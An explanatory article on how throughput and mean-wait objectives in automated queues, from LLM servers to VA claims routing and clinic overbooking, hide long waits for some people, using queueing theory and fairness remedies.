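# Who waits when automated systems maximize throughput, and how to set AI objectives over the whole distribution of waits

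## What a throughput objective counts and what it leaves out

Many services cannot deal with everyone at once, so they keep a queue and need a rule for choosing the next case. Clerks, nurses and telephone operators used to apply that rule, but software now does much of the choosing. Scheduling programs give out appointments, and routing software picks which caller reaches an agent next. The National Work Queue of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) distributes benefit claims from the whole country to regional offices every day by pre-programmed rules, according to the record of a 2024 US House hearing. Servers that run large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make the same choice many times a second, and there too "the ordering decides who waits" (*VelServe*, Datta, Khare and colleagues, 2026).

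Organisations usually judge these systems by volume or by an average. The Social Security Administration, which runs public pensions and disability insurance in the United States, cut its average time to answer a call from 28 minutes in fiscal year 2024 to 5.6 minutes in fiscal year 2026. It used call routing software and voice recognition handling 40 percent of calls, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). A senior Department of Veterans Affairs official told Congress that the average claim now takes 81 days, down from 141 in January 2025 (GovExec, 2026). Neither average shows how long the longest waits were, or whether they grew.

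### The basic quantities

Throughput is the number of cases a system completes per unit of time. Waiting time runs from the moment a person asks for service until the service starts, and response time also includes the service. The length of a measured wait depends on when measurement starts. The Social Security Administration's *Commissioner Bisignano Sends End of Year Letter to Congress* (2025) reports that visitors with an appointment at a Social Security office waited about six minutes on average. That figure covers only the wait inside the office, while a wait counted from the request for the appointment would also include the days or weeks before the visit.

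Load, written ρ, is the share of capacity that arriving work uses. The lecture notes *Slay Your Delays* (Scully, 2025) define it for a single server as the arrival rate multiplied by the average service time. If six callers an hour each need eight minutes, they bring 48 minutes of work per hour, so one agent has a load of 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is capacity slack. When calls arrive at random, delays grow without limit as ρ nears 1.

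A percentile describes one point in the distribution of waits. If the 95th percentile is 20 minutes, 95 percent of people wait 20 minutes or less. The tail is the set of longest waits. *Beyond Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers who run AI models often mark the tail at the 95th or 99th percentile. It adds that average figures can look harmless while long requests starve, which in queueing means that they keep losing their turn to others.

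### Little's law

One equation connects the size of a queue to the time people spend in it. John Little proved it in 1961:

average number present = arrival rate × average time present

*Little's Law and Related Results* (Wolff, 2011) illustrates Little's law with a friend's wine cellar. The cellar holds about 3,000 bottles and the friend drinks about 300 a year, so a bottle spends ten years there on average. The law holds because adding up the length of every person's stay gives the same total, in person-hours, as adding up the number of people present hour by hour. People who are still inside when the counting stops cause a small error, which becomes negligible over a long period if the arrival rate and the average stay settle to finite values.

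The law holds for any order of service, which makes it useful but also limits what anyone can learn from it. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims a week and has 12,000 on hand, and both numbers are steady. The average claim then takes twelve weeks, whether every claim takes twelve weeks or most take two weeks and some take two years.

### When capacity is sufficient

Scully points out that a single server reduces the total work in the system at the same rate whichever job it serves. The amount of work left therefore does not depend on the order of service, as long as the server stays busy whenever there is work to do. If the load is below 1, the server can keep up, so in the long run jobs leave at the rate they arrive. Oldest-first, newest-first and random order all have this same long-run throughput. An instruction to maximize throughput therefore gives the system no reason to prefer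 one order to another, and some other part of the design, or accident, determines who waits.

Dai, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference and AI Agents*, prove a version of this result for servers that run language models. In each round, such a server processes a batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) from many requests, up to a fixed budget. Below a certain arrival rate, every scheduler that fills the batch whenever enough work is waiting keeps the queue stable. Above that rate, the backlog grows without limit under every scheduler.

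We can calculate the threshold from their measurements. For one 34-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor, a round takes 11.28 milliseconds plus 35.47 milliseconds for each block of 128 tokens. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, a round lasts about 295 milliseconds and the server handles about 3,470 tokens per second. If requests average 241 tokens, including both prompt and answer, the server reaches capacity at about 14.4 requests per second. Dai and colleagues sent the same model requests of that average length at 14 per second. Queues kept growing under two schedulers that sometimes leave part of a batch empty, FasterTransformer and the original version of vLLM.

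So order affects throughput when it causes a system to waste capacity. Dai and colleagues find further exceptions when requests circle back through several servers and when the operator caps the number of requests in a batch.

Throughput also depends on the period over which it is counted. A clerk who starts Monday with one eight-hour case and eight one-hour cases will finish eight cases that day by taking the short ones first, but only one by taking the long one first. By Tuesday evening the total is nine either way. A daily or quarterly target therefore rewards picking quick cases even when the queue is stable. Some throughput claims in the literature on AI servers may be best read as claims about a limited period. *Ranking Before Serving* (2025) describes a scheduler that predicts the length of each answer and serves the shortest first to raise throughput, with an extra rule to keep long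 requests from waiting indefinitely. *Asymptotic Optimality of cμ-Rule for LLM Inference Scheduling under Memory Constraint* (2026) states its throughput result explicitly for finite workloads.

### Ten cases, two orders

An example adapted from *Online Scheduling on Identical Machines using SRPT* (Fox and Moseley, 2010) shows that two orders of serving cases can produce very different waits even when the usual measures agree. One server handles each case in one hour. Two cases arrive at hour 0 and one more arrives at each of hours 1 to 8, for ten in all.

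Under oldest-first, the server takes one of the two initial cases at once and the other at hour 1. By then the third case has arrived, and it waits until hour 2. Each later arrival also finds one case ahead of it, so nine people wait one hour each.

Under newest-first, the server again starts with one of the two initial cases. Every hour from hour 1 to hour 8, it takes the person who has just arrived. The other initial case starts at hour 9, so that person waits nine hours and nobody else waits.

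| | Oldest-first | Newest-first |
|---|---|---|
| Cases completed by hour 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean wait | 0.9 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Median wait | 1 hour | 0 |
| 90th percentile | 1 hour | 0 |
| Share starting within half an hour | 10% | 90% |
| Longest wait | 1 hour | 9 hours |

In both columns, one case arrives per hour over the ten hours and the average response time is 1.9 hours, so by Little's law an average of 1.9 people are present. The number of people present is also the same in both columns at every moment.

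The means are equal because, as Wolff shows, changing the order of service doesn't change the mean wait when the order doesn't depend on how long each case will take. The order does affect how widely waits vary, with oldest-first giving the smallest variance. A system that knows how long cases will take can lower the mean by serving short ones first, but long cases then wait longer, by an amount that depends on the load.

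The nine-hour wait also depends on the server having no spare capacity. If nobody had arrived at hour 4, the newest-first server would have started the case left waiting then. Spare capacity eventually ends starvation, but in a busy system that can take a long time.

### When capacity falls short

Once work arrives faster than the system can do it, some cases will not get served in any reasonable time, and people start to give up. A throughput objective then strongly favors quick cases, because an hour of capacity completes more of them.

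Dong and Ibrahim (2021), in *On the SRPT Scheduling Discipline in Many-Server Queues with Impatient Customers*, work out how strong that preference for short cases is. They study a large service with many servers, where more work arrives than the servers can handle, the system knows how long each case will take, and people leave when their patience runs out. The rule always serves the cases with the least work remaining, and it can interrupt a long case to start a short one. As the system grows, outcomes split at a threshold length τ, where the work from shorter cases exactly fills the capacity. People with cases shorter than τ are served immediately, while those with longer cases wait, give up and leave unserved.

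No other order completes more cases in this limit. An order that ignores length, such as oldest-first, completes a share 1/ρ of arrivals. Shortest-first completes

(1/ρ) × (average length of all cases ÷ average length of cases below τ)

which is always more, because the cases below τ are shorter than average. Take ρ = 1.4, the load that Dong and Ibrahim use in their comparisons, and suppose that service times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones. Oldest-first then serves about 71 percent of arrivals and shortest-first about 92 percent. The other 8 percent are the people whose cases need more than roughly two and a half times the average service, and not one of them gets it. The more unequal the cases, the greater the gain in throughput.

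Serving twenty-one more people in every hundred is a real gain, and a service that gives everyone the same small benefit might reasonably accept the trade-off. But the people who lose are those with long cases, and in a benefits office or a clinic a long case is often a complicated one. Dong and Ibrahim prove that, in the same limit, shortest-first gives the lowest average wait, zero, among people who are served and the highest among people who give up. A manager who averages waits only over completed cases would therefore see no queue and miss the people who gave up.

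### Objectives, constraints and reported metrics

An objective is the quantity that a system maximizes or minimizes when it picks the next case. A constraint is a condition that every choice must satisfy, even if that worsens the objective. A reported metric is a number that people read afterwards and that doesn't have to affect the choice. The same quantity, such as the 95th percentile of waiting time, can be used in any of these ways, with very different results for the people in the queue.

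AI serving keeps the objective and the constraint fairly distinct. For requests that need an immediate answer, Dai and colleagues describe the common practice as maximizing throughput subject to a latency target, such as finishing 99 percent of requests within a set time. For overnight work, the main concern is throughput. Datta and colleagues combine the two by measuring the highest request rate at which at least 90 percent of requests meet their latency targets. Up to one request in ten can miss its target, and the measure treats being late by a second the same as being late by a minute.

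The U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) publishes the average age of its pending claims, the average number of days to complete a claim, the number of claims older than 125 days and the share completed within 125 days. It had also reported that its strategy was to finish the claims of the longest-waiting veterans first. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Delays Occurred in Some Veterans' Benefits Claims While Awaiting Decision* (2024) found that the benefits administration completed about 433,000 claims from May through July 2022, most of them within 125 days. But on August 1 of that year, 10,541 claims at least a year old were ready for a decision and the National Work Queue, the software that distributes claims, had not sent them to any office. They made up just under 5 percent of the undistributed claims awaiting a decision.

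The deputy director of the division that runs the queue told the inspectors that oldest-first was a guiding principle, not a requirement. A claim's age was reported and counted toward its score, but it was never a constraint, because the division did not have to send a claim out once it reached a certain age. The scoring rules gave the same age value to every claim between 126 and 364 days old, so a younger claim could overtake a much older one because of a minor scoring rule. One claim had reached 566 days, 488 of them in the queue awaiting a decision, without ranking high enough to be sent out.

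Staffing also contributed to the delays. Over 99 percent of the year-old claims concerned herbicide exposure and needed specialized teams, which managers had deliberately kept small to control quality and to manage other claims. Once a team is full, the software stops sending it claims but keeps sending them to other teams. A system can therefore be stable for most of its users and overloaded for a few, and the total number of completed claims will not show the overload. The inspectors did not blame the published averages for the delays, and nothing in their account suggests that anyone meant to neglect these veterans. The division has since added finer age steps to its rules.

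Whoever writes or audits the objective of such a system therefore has to specify the distribution of waits as well as its mean, and decide which parts are binding. The wording of a binding rule affects which policies it excludes. In the ten-case example, a rule that nobody may wait more than two hours excludes newest-first, while a rule that 90 percent of people must start within half an hour excludes oldest-first but still allows one person to wait nine hours.

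## Working out who waits when some cases are served first

When a system serves some people early, other people wait longer. For a single server, queueing theory can predict how much longer from figures that most organisations could collect for each type of case: how often it arrives, how long it takes on average and how much that time varies.

A priority class is a set of cases that the system serves before or after others. Some organisations set up classes openly, as a hospital does when it sorts patients by urgency. A system can also create unwritten classes by ordering people by predicted case length or risk, and the same arithmetic applies to these.

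### The sum that stays fixed

Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved that one weighted sum of waits comes out the same under many different orders of service. If ρ_k is the load that class k brings and W_k is its mean wait, then

ρ_1W_1 + ρ_2W_2 + … + ρ_KW_K = constant

This conservation law fixes the total of the classes' waits, each weighted by the capacity the class uses. Any order that shortens one class's wait must therefore lengthen another's.

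Dijkstra (1982), in *On Kleinrock's Theorem*, gives a very short proof that, for one server, the order of service doesn't change the total of each case's wait multiplied by its length. Suppose a clerk has a two-hour case and a six-hour case waiting. The short case waits six hours if the long one goes first, and the long case waits two hours if the short one does. The product is 12 either way. Repeatedly swapping neighbours can turn any order of a queue into any other, and no swap changes this total. The total number of hours waited does change, falling from six to two when the clerk takes the short case first, so serving short cases first lowers the average wait.

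The version for classes follows from Scully's point that the amount of work in a single-server system does not depend on the order of service. The average work in the system is therefore fixed, as is the part that belongs to the case in service, so the average work in the queue is fixed too. By Little's law, class k has on average (arrival rate × W_k) cases waiting, and multiplying by their mean length gives the class's work in the queue, ρ_kW_k. Adding this up over all classes gives Kleinrock's sum.

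The law holds only if the server never idles while somebody waits and finishes each case it starts. Arrivals and service times must also not depend on the order of service, so the law fails if people give up, or if a patient's condition worsens during the wait and treatment takes longer. *The M/G/1 priority system*, a set of lecture notes, adds that the order must not depend on how long individual cases take. A rule may favor a class whose cases are short on average, but it must not pick out the short cases within that class. Dijkstra's version does not need this condition because it uses the actual length of every case.

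The law may not hold with more than one server. In Dijkstra's counterexample, three people arrive together at two servers, two with one-hour cases and one with a two-hour case. If both short cases start at once, the long one waits an hour, and the sum of the waits, each multiplied by the length of its case, is 2. If the long case and one short case start at once, the other short case waits an hour and the sum is 1. For a large office or a server farm, then, the law shows the direction of the trade-off but not its exact size.

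### The wait in each class

A closely related formula gives each class's mean wait. It assumes one server, random (Poisson) arrivals and no interruption of a case once it has started. Number the classes from 1, the highest priority, downwards. Then

W_k = W_0 / ((1 − σ_{k−1})(1 − σ_k))

where σ_k is the combined load of classes 1 to k, and σ_0 is zero. W_0 is the mean residual work, the average time still needed to finish the case in service when a new one arrives, counted as zero if the server is free. It equals half the sum, over all classes, of the arrival rate times the mean squared service time. Long and variable cases raise W_0 for everybody, including the top class, because even the most urgent arrival has to let the current case finish.

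Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, derives the formula by adding up what a new arrival waits for. A class 1 arrival waits for the case in service and the class 1 cases already in the queue, so W_1 = W_0 + ρ_1W_1, which gives W_0/(1 − ρ_1). A class 2 arrival waits for the case in service, all the cases of both classes already in the queue, and every class 1 case that arrives during the wait and goes ahead. The longer the wait, the more class 1 cases arrive and go ahead, and each one makes the wait longer still.

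Under oldest-first, the mean wait is W_0/(1 − ρ). By the formula, the last class's mean wait is this value divided by (1 − the load from all higher classes). If higher classes use 80 percent of capacity, the last class waits five times as long on average as it would under oldest-first. Virtamo notes that if total load exceeds 1, the queues of the lowest classes grow without bound, but classes high enough in the order can still have short waits.

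### An example in which the mean does not move

Suppose one caseworker handles urgent and ordinary claims. Service times for both kinds are exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour. The load is 0.6 from urgent claims and 0.3 from ordinary ones. The mean squared service time of an exponential distribution is twice the square of its mean, so W_0 is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 hours. If the caseworker always takes the oldest claim first, both kinds wait 0.9/0.1 = 9 hours on average.

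If the caseworker takes urgent claims first, urgent claims wait 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 hours and ordinary claims wait 0.9/(0.4 × 0.1) = 22.5 hours. There are two urgent claims for every ordinary one, so the mean over all claims is still 9 hours. When classes have equal mean service times, their loads are proportional to their numbers, so the fixed sum also fixes the mean. Someone who tracked only the mean would not see that a third of claimants now wait two and a half times as long as before.

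How much longer other people wait depends on how much work goes ahead of them. If the caseworker served the smaller, ordinary class first, its wait would fall to 1.3 hours and the urgent claims would wait 12.9 hours. The total load matters even more. At a load of 0.5 with the same two-to-one mix, giving urgent claims priority cuts their wait from 1 hour to 0.75 and raises the ordinary wait from 1 hour to 1.5. A priority rule tested in a quiet month can therefore look harmless but cause long waits for the people served last when the office fills up.

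Letting urgent claims interrupt ordinary ones widens the gap between their waits a little. Virtamo's formulas for that case give a wait of 1.5 hours for an urgent claim and 24 hours for an ordinary one, including the time the ordinary claim sits half finished.

### An example in which the mean nearly halves

Now let the claims differ in length. Short claims average half an hour and arrive at 0.8 an hour. Long claims average two hours and arrive at 0.25 an hour. Their loads are 0.4 and 0.5, so the total is again 0.9. Service times within each class are exponential, so W_0 is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.2 hours.

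| Order | Wait, short claims | Wait, long claims | Mean over all claims | Load-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest-first | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | 10.8 |
| Short claims first | 2 hours | 20 hours | 6.3 hours | 10.8 |
| Long claims first | 24 hours | 2.4 hours | 18.9 hours | 10.8 |

Taking short claims first cuts the mean wait from 12 hours to 6.3 but raises the wait for long claims from 12 hours to 20. The sum of all waits, weighted by the work in each claim, stays fixed. A long claim holds four times as much work as a short one, so each extra hour that a long claim waits removes four hours of waiting among short claims. Because the mean gives each person equal weight, this exchange counts as a net saving of three hours.

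An organisation that reports only the mean will therefore report a large improvement, and the 76 percent of people with short claims will indeed wait much less. The change can also be defended on the grounds that it makes waits more proportional to the time each claim takes. Under oldest-first, a person with a half-hour claim waits 24 times as long as the claim takes, and a person with a two-hour claim waits six times as long. With short claims first, the multiples are four and ten. Whether waits should be equal in hours or proportional to service time is a choice of criterion that can't be settled by arithmetic.

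Grouping cases into two classes also hides differences within each class. *The M/G/1 priority system* analyzes a server that finishes each case before starting the next and always picks the waiting case that will take the least time. It assumes exponential service times with a mean of one hour.

| Length of case | Share of cases that are longer | Mean wait at load 0.5 | Mean wait at load 0.9 | Mean wait at load 0.95 |
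|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37% | 0.7 hours | 1.6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 3 hours | 5% | 1.4 hours | 11.5 hours | 16.6 hours |
| 5 hours | 0.7% | 1.9 hours | 48.4 hours | 121.6 hours |
| 10 hours | 0.005% | 2.0 hours | 89.2 hours | 372.9 hours |
| All cases, shortest-first | | 0.7 hours | 3.2 hours | 5.3 hours |
| All cases, oldest-first | | 1 hour | 9 hours | 19 hours |

At a load of 0.95, more than 95 percent of cases wait less than they would under oldest-first, but a case that takes five hours waits more than six times as long. Neither the mean nor the median shows that a few people wait much longer.

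### Weighing length against the cost of delay

Length is only one reason to put a case ahead. If delay harms some people more than others, the order should presumably take account of it, and queueing theory has a standard rule for doing so. Harchol-Balter and Scully, in *The most common queueing theory questions asked by computer systems practitioners*, describe it as giving each case an index:

index = cost of an hour's delay ÷ remaining service time

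The server takes the case with the highest index. Queueing theorists call this the cμ rule, where c is the cost of delay and μ is the speed of service, or one divided by the service time. Harchol-Balter and Scully note that the rule minimizes the total expected cost of delay in many settings, including a single server with random arrivals, though it can fail to do so for a worst-case sequence of arrivals.

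To apply the rule to short and long claims, suppose an hour's delay has a weight of 1 for a short claim and c for a long one. The indexes are 1/0.5 = 2 and c/2, so long claims go first only if c is more than 4. When c is 4, all the orders in the earlier table give the same total weighted delay, 21.6 per hour of operation, because the weights are then proportional to the lengths of the claims and the conservation law fixes the total.

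A system that minimizes the plain mean wait sets every c to 1, so it ignores differences in how much delay hurts people. If delay hurt people with long claims ten times as much as people with short ones, the total harm would be 51.6 per hour under short-first and 25.2 under long-first, but the system would still serve short claims first. Even with correct values of c, the cμ rule can put a person with a serious need and a long case last, because it minimizes total harm. If delay hurts people with long claims three times as much, the rule still serves them last, because serving one of them holds up four times as much other work.

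### Shortest remaining work first

Shortest-remaining-processing-time (SRPT), the rule that Dong and Ibrahim studied in an overloaded service, gives priority to the case with the least work left, so a long case gains priority as the server works through it. Harchol-Balter (2013), in *Scheduling*, states that SRPT achieves the lowest possible mean response time on every sequence of arrivals. It keeps the number of people in the system as low as possible at each moment, and by Little's law, fewer people present means less time per person on average.

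That result holds for one server. With several servers, *Outperforming Multiserver SRPT at All Loads* (2025) proves that a modified policy has a lower mean response time than SRPT at every load. Wierman's *Scheduling for Today's Computer Systems* (2007) shows that SRPT does only slightly better than simpler policies when load is low or cases are of similar length, but far better when load is moderate or high and lengths vary widely.

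Bansal and Harchol-Balter (2001), in *Analysis of SRPT Scheduling*, found the unfairness of SRPT to long cases "surprisingly small". Designers have long avoided SRPT for fear that it starves those cases, and the two-class example gives that fear some support. The paper compares SRPT with processor sharing, under which the server divides its capacity equally among everyone present. Computer scientists often treat processor sharing as the standard of fairness because it slows every case by the same factor, 1/(1 − ρ), whatever its length. For a single server with random arrivals and any distribution of lengths, if the load is at most one half, a case of any length has an expected response time under SRPT no longer than under processor sharing. Harchol-Balter calls this the All-Can-Win theorem in her textbook.

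The argument compares the time a case can lose by waiting under SRPT with the time it saves relative to sharing. Take a case of length x, let ρ_t be the load from cases shorter than t, and let A be the area between ρ and ρ_t as t runs from 0 to x. Under SRPT, the case waits at most A/(2(1 − ρ)²) before it starts. Once it has started, only arrivals shorter than its remaining work can interrupt it, whereas under sharing it shares capacity with every other case. This saves at least A/(1 − ρ), which covers the wait whenever ρ is at most one half.

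Much depends on using processor sharing as the comparison. The next table applies the standard formulas to a ten-hour case when service times are exponential with a mean of one hour.

| Load | Oldest-first | Processor sharing | SRPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 hours | 20 hours | 19.4 hours |
| 0.9 | 19 hours | 100 hours | 152 hours |

At a load of 0.5, the long case takes slightly less time than under processor sharing, but over eight hours longer than under oldest-first. At a load of 0.9, it takes longer than under either. Processor sharing is a natural comparison for a computer that switches among tasks thousands of times a second, and perhaps for a caseworker who keeps forty files open and does a little on each. For a clinic or telephone line that now takes people in turn, the theorem does not guarantee that people with long cases will be better off.

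Still, there is less reason to fear starvation under SRPT than the load condition suggests, because exponential job lengths are a hard case for it. In many computer systems, a tiny share of jobs brings most of the work. Harchol-Balter and Scully cite a study of Google's Borg scheduler in which the largest 1 percent of jobs made up 99 percent of the load. Suppose the top 1 percent bring more than half the work. A job just below that group is longer than almost all others, but under SRPT less than half the load can go ahead of it, while under processor sharing it competes with the whole load. The very largest jobs have to wait until no job with less work left is present, but their remaining work shrinks as they are served, which moves them up the order.

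Harchol-Balter, Schroeder and colleagues tested this on a real web server in *Size-based Scheduling to Improve Web Performance*. They changed the Linux operating system so that the server sent small files first, using six priority levels based on how much of each file remained, and replayed recorded web traffic. At a load of 0.95, only 500 requests out of a million finished later than under equal sharing. In one version of the experiment, the largest request took 9.5 seconds instead of 8.0. The paper also reports a proof by Bender and colleagues that SRPT can slow a large file by any factor under a worst-case sequence of arrivals, so the delay depends on the pattern of arrivals as well as on file sizes.

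Long cases therefore lose little, or even gain, if load is moderate or if a very few enormous cases account for most of the work. *SPLIT* (Li, Harchol-Balter and Scheller-Wolf, 2026) describes SRPT as close to the best possible policy for extreme waits, too, on a single server when work is concentrated in this way. Public services probably look different. Clinic appointments differ in length by a factor of perhaps five or ten, whereas files on a web server differ in size by a factor of thousands, and many public queues run close to capacity. Anyone who relies on the 2001 result to defend a shortest-first rule in such a service should first check the load, the distribution of lengths and the order the rule would replace.

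### Predictions that act as priority classes

A web server can read a file's size before sending it, but in most services nobody knows how long a case will take until it is done, so a scheduler that favors short cases has to rely on estimates. A network router, for example, has no information in advance about how much data a connection will carry. Wierman describes designs that favor the connections that have sent the least so far, because a connection that has already sent a lot probably has a lot left. These designs cut average delay sharply but starved long transfers such as streaming video.

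A predictive model can estimate the length of each claim instead, and each person's place in the queue then depends on that prediction. In the earlier example of short and long claims, suppose a model labels every long claim correctly but labels a fifth of the short ones as long. Claims labelled short then bring a load of 0.32 and wait 1.8 hours, while claims labelled long wait 17.6 hours. A short claim therefore waits 1.8 or 17.6 hours depending on its label, yet the mean wait over all claims is still only 8 hours, a third below the oldest-first figure. If the model mislabels short claims more often for one group, such as people who write in a second language, that group in effect has a lower priority, even though no rule requires it.

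Even an accurate prediction can sort people into classes by race or income if those traits correlate with what the model predicts. The best-documented example is the overbooking of medical appointments. Samorani, Harris and colleagues studied it in *Overbooked and Overlooked* (2021), using data from a large specialty clinic.

### How overbooking sorts patients

Patients who miss appointments leave doctors idle, so clinics often give two patients the same slot, expecting that one won't come. Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, explain how current systems choose the two. A machine learning model estimates each patient's probability of attending, using features that can include past no-shows, the day of the week, zip code, marital status and employment. An optimization program then assigns patients to slots to minimize the schedule cost,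 a weighted sum of the patients' waiting time and the provider's idle time and overtime.

The optimal schedule puts the patients least likely to attend in the shared slots or the slots immediately after them. Shanklin and colleagues illustrate this with five patients in four half-hour slots. Patient a has the first slot, d and e share the second, c has the third, and b has the fourth. Patients a and b are more likely to attend than the other three. If d and e both come, one of them waits half an hour, and so does c. Patient b waits only if c, d and e all come, and patient a never waits.

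To see why the program chooses this arrangement, suppose that a and b each attend with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.6. If d and e share a slot, both turn up 36 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for a and b. Pairing d and e therefore causes fewer delays in the clinic as a whole. But when they attend, d and e wait nine minutes on average and c waits nearly eleven, while b waits about six and a half and a does not wait at all. The patients with lower predicted attendance wait longest when they do come, even if they arrive on time.

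In the clinic's data, Black patients had a higher no-show rate than other patients. Shanklin and colleagues link such differences to low income, and Healthcare Brew's *Black patients wait longer to see their doc* (2023) mentions time off work, transport and childcare. The program can place Black patients disproportionately in the worse slots without using anyone's race. Samorani and colleagues found that state-of-the-art scheduling made Black patients in the data wait about 30 percent longer than others. This figure covers time in the waiting room on the day, not the days or weeks before the appointment.

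The gap could also reinforce itself. *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, Samorani's earlier summary of the work, suggests that a bad experience may make patients less engaged and lead to more no-shows. A model retrained on those no-shows would then place the same patients in shared slots more often. This mechanism is plausible but unmeasured. Data from SickKids, a children's hospital, offer some indirect support for a link between patients' circumstances and both no-shows and long waits. *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* covers 42,795 patients from 2018 to 2021 and reports that income and the number of caregivers affected the likelihood of both missing an appointment and spending more than an hour in the waiting room.

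### Four remedies and their cost

Samorani and colleagues tried several ways to close the racial gap in waits. Shanklin and colleagues report how much of the gap remained and how much schedule quality fell, compared with the standard method.

| Method | Racial gap in mean wait | Loss in schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prediction and objective | about 30% | none |
| No individual predictions | none | 14% |
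| Predictions without socio-economic features | 10% | 4% |
| Objective that protects the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Objective that protects the racial group expected to wait longest | not significant | 1% |

If the clinic drops the predictions, it treats all patients as equally likely to attend. This removes the gap but also gives up everything the clinic gained from prediction. Removing features such as zip code and employment status only partly closes the gap, because a patient's record of past no-shows still correlates with race. It also makes the model less accurate.

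The other two remedies keep the model and change the objective. The race-aware version replaces the waiting time of all patients with the waiting time of the racial group that would otherwise wait longest. This removed the significant gap and reduced schedule quality by about 1 percent. The loss is probably small because a clinic has many patients with similar attendance probabilities. Exchanging the slots of two such patients from different groups hardly affects schedule quality, but the standard objective doesn't reward the exchange.

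The race-unaware version minimizes the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest, whoever they are. Its 8 percent gap is much smaller than 30 percent but not zero, and even people involved in the research describe this result differently. The abstract of *Overbooked and Overlooked* states that the race-unaware methods "fail to obtain both efficiency and fairness", while Shanklin and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that study, write that this version largely avoids the trade-off.

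These results come from one clinic's data and from simulations. Healthcare Brew reports that roughly 60 percent of the clinic's patients are white and 30 percent are Black. The loss in efficiency from avoiding the racial gap could differ in another clinic, because it depends on how strongly attendance and race correlate and on how full the schedule is. Still, the comparison shows that a large racial gap can come almost entirely from the choice of objective, and that an objective with nearly the same efficiency can avoid it.

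### The dispute over using race in the objective

The most effective remedy requires the scheduler to use each patient's race. Shanklin and colleagues expect critics to object that this brings racism back into a process that software might have made neutral. They answer that the supposedly neutral process already produces unequal waits, and that ignoring race leaves the inequality in place. They call reluctance to use race "squeamishness", but they don't name one remedy as best for every use.

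Their answer is persuasive about outcomes, but it deals less fully with objections that don't rest on discomfort. One is that the race-aware objective protects a group's average, so it can meet the clinic's equality target while a white patient with no car and a poor attendance record still gets the shared slot. The race-unaware objective protects that patient. Another is that the clinic has to record race, put people of mixed background into a single category, and persuade patients that it uses the information for their benefit.

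The law is a further difficulty. Shanklin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that US law regulates the explicit use of sensitive data such as race in housing, lending and hiring but not in healthcare, and Samorani described healthcare to Healthcare Brew as "quite unregulated" in this respect. 2019 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration discouraged the use of sensitive data in critical tasks such as diagnosis, but appointment scheduling may not count as one. Shanklin and colleagues also cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because of their racial effect. The case concerned employment, but it shows that an organisation can face legal trouble for correcting a disparity as well as for causing one. Leaving race out of a model does not remove the legal risk, because the model can still discriminate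 through proxies such as zip code, and the rules on proxies differ between countries.

Shanklin and colleagues also mention keeping the objective and adding a distributional constraint. If 30 percent of patients are Black, the program might be limited to schedules that give Black patients at least 20 percent of the good slots. A version without race would reserve 20 percent of the good slots for the third of patients with the highest no-show risk. This version would probably be easier for a clinic to defend, and it would help everyone the model rates as unlikely to attend. Both 20 percent figures are only illustrations, and both are weak constraints, because a group with 30 percent of the patients and 20 percent of the good slots still does worse than the rest.

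### Newer predictive schedulers

Researchers continue to develop both prediction and overbooking for appointment scheduling. *Block Scheduling in Two-stage Outpatient Clinics* (2025) designs templates for a clinic's day and tests them with no-show rates of 20 percent for some types of patient and 30 percent for others. For every ten patients of the types with the 20 percent rate, it adds two bookings, and in one of its two overbooking schedules each shared position holds two patients of the same type. A type with a higher no-show rate would therefore get more shared positions per patient. An auditor can at least see the patient types in the template.

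They are harder to see when each patient has a separate probability of attending. *Stochastic Appointment Scheduling with Patient-and-Time-Dependent Probability Distributions* (2026) models attendance this way and cites *Overbooked and Overlooked*. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, to decide when to double-book. A policy learned this way need not contain a list of classes.

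*A Predictive-Prescriptive Analytics Framework for Fair Computed Tomography Scheduling* (2026) schedules outpatient CT scans using predictions of how long the examination and the radiologist's report will each take. Its optimization model includes fairness in both the allocation of patients and the radiologists' workload. It calculates a range of schedules that balance the model's aims differently, so a manager can see what each schedule gives up. The paper notes that appointment models rarely consider fairness, which suggests that the 30 percent gap at one clinic has not yet changed common practice in the field.

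An auditor can look for hidden classes without understanding how such a model works, by dividing people into bands by their predicted risk or length and treating each band as a priority class. If the system serves the bands in order and behaves more or less like a single server, the formula for W_k gives a rough forecast of the waits. The formula does not apply to appointment schedules, but replaying past bookings through the scheduler shows how long each band would have waited. Comparing the race, language, disability or income of the people in each band then shows whom the prediction has moved to the back of the queue.

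## Measuring waits, including those of people who give up

An audit of who waits needs a record of how long each person waited. Most organisations keep good records of the cases they finish and worse records of people who hung up, never got through or put off asking. Leaving these people out usually makes a service look faster than it is.

### What to record

A sound measurement takes five steps:

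1. Start the clock when a person first asks for service, and keep it running through transfers, callbacks and repeat calls.
2. Follow every case to its end. Record when it ended and whether the person got service, gave up, or lost their place because the system removed the case.
3. Count dropouts as a share of everyone who asked.
4. Report percentiles as well as the mean, separately for each type of request and each group of people.
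5. Record any estimate of the wait that people received, so that someone can compare it with the actual wait.

If a wait starts with a person's first call, someone who gets a busy message on Monday and reaches an employee on Tuesday, after five minutes on hold, has waited a day. A log that records each call separately shows one failed call and one five-minute wait.

One useful figure, which needs no statistical method, is the share of all people requesting service who get it within a given time, such as an hour. People who gave up stay in the denominator, so the figure can't improve just because the organisation stops counting them.

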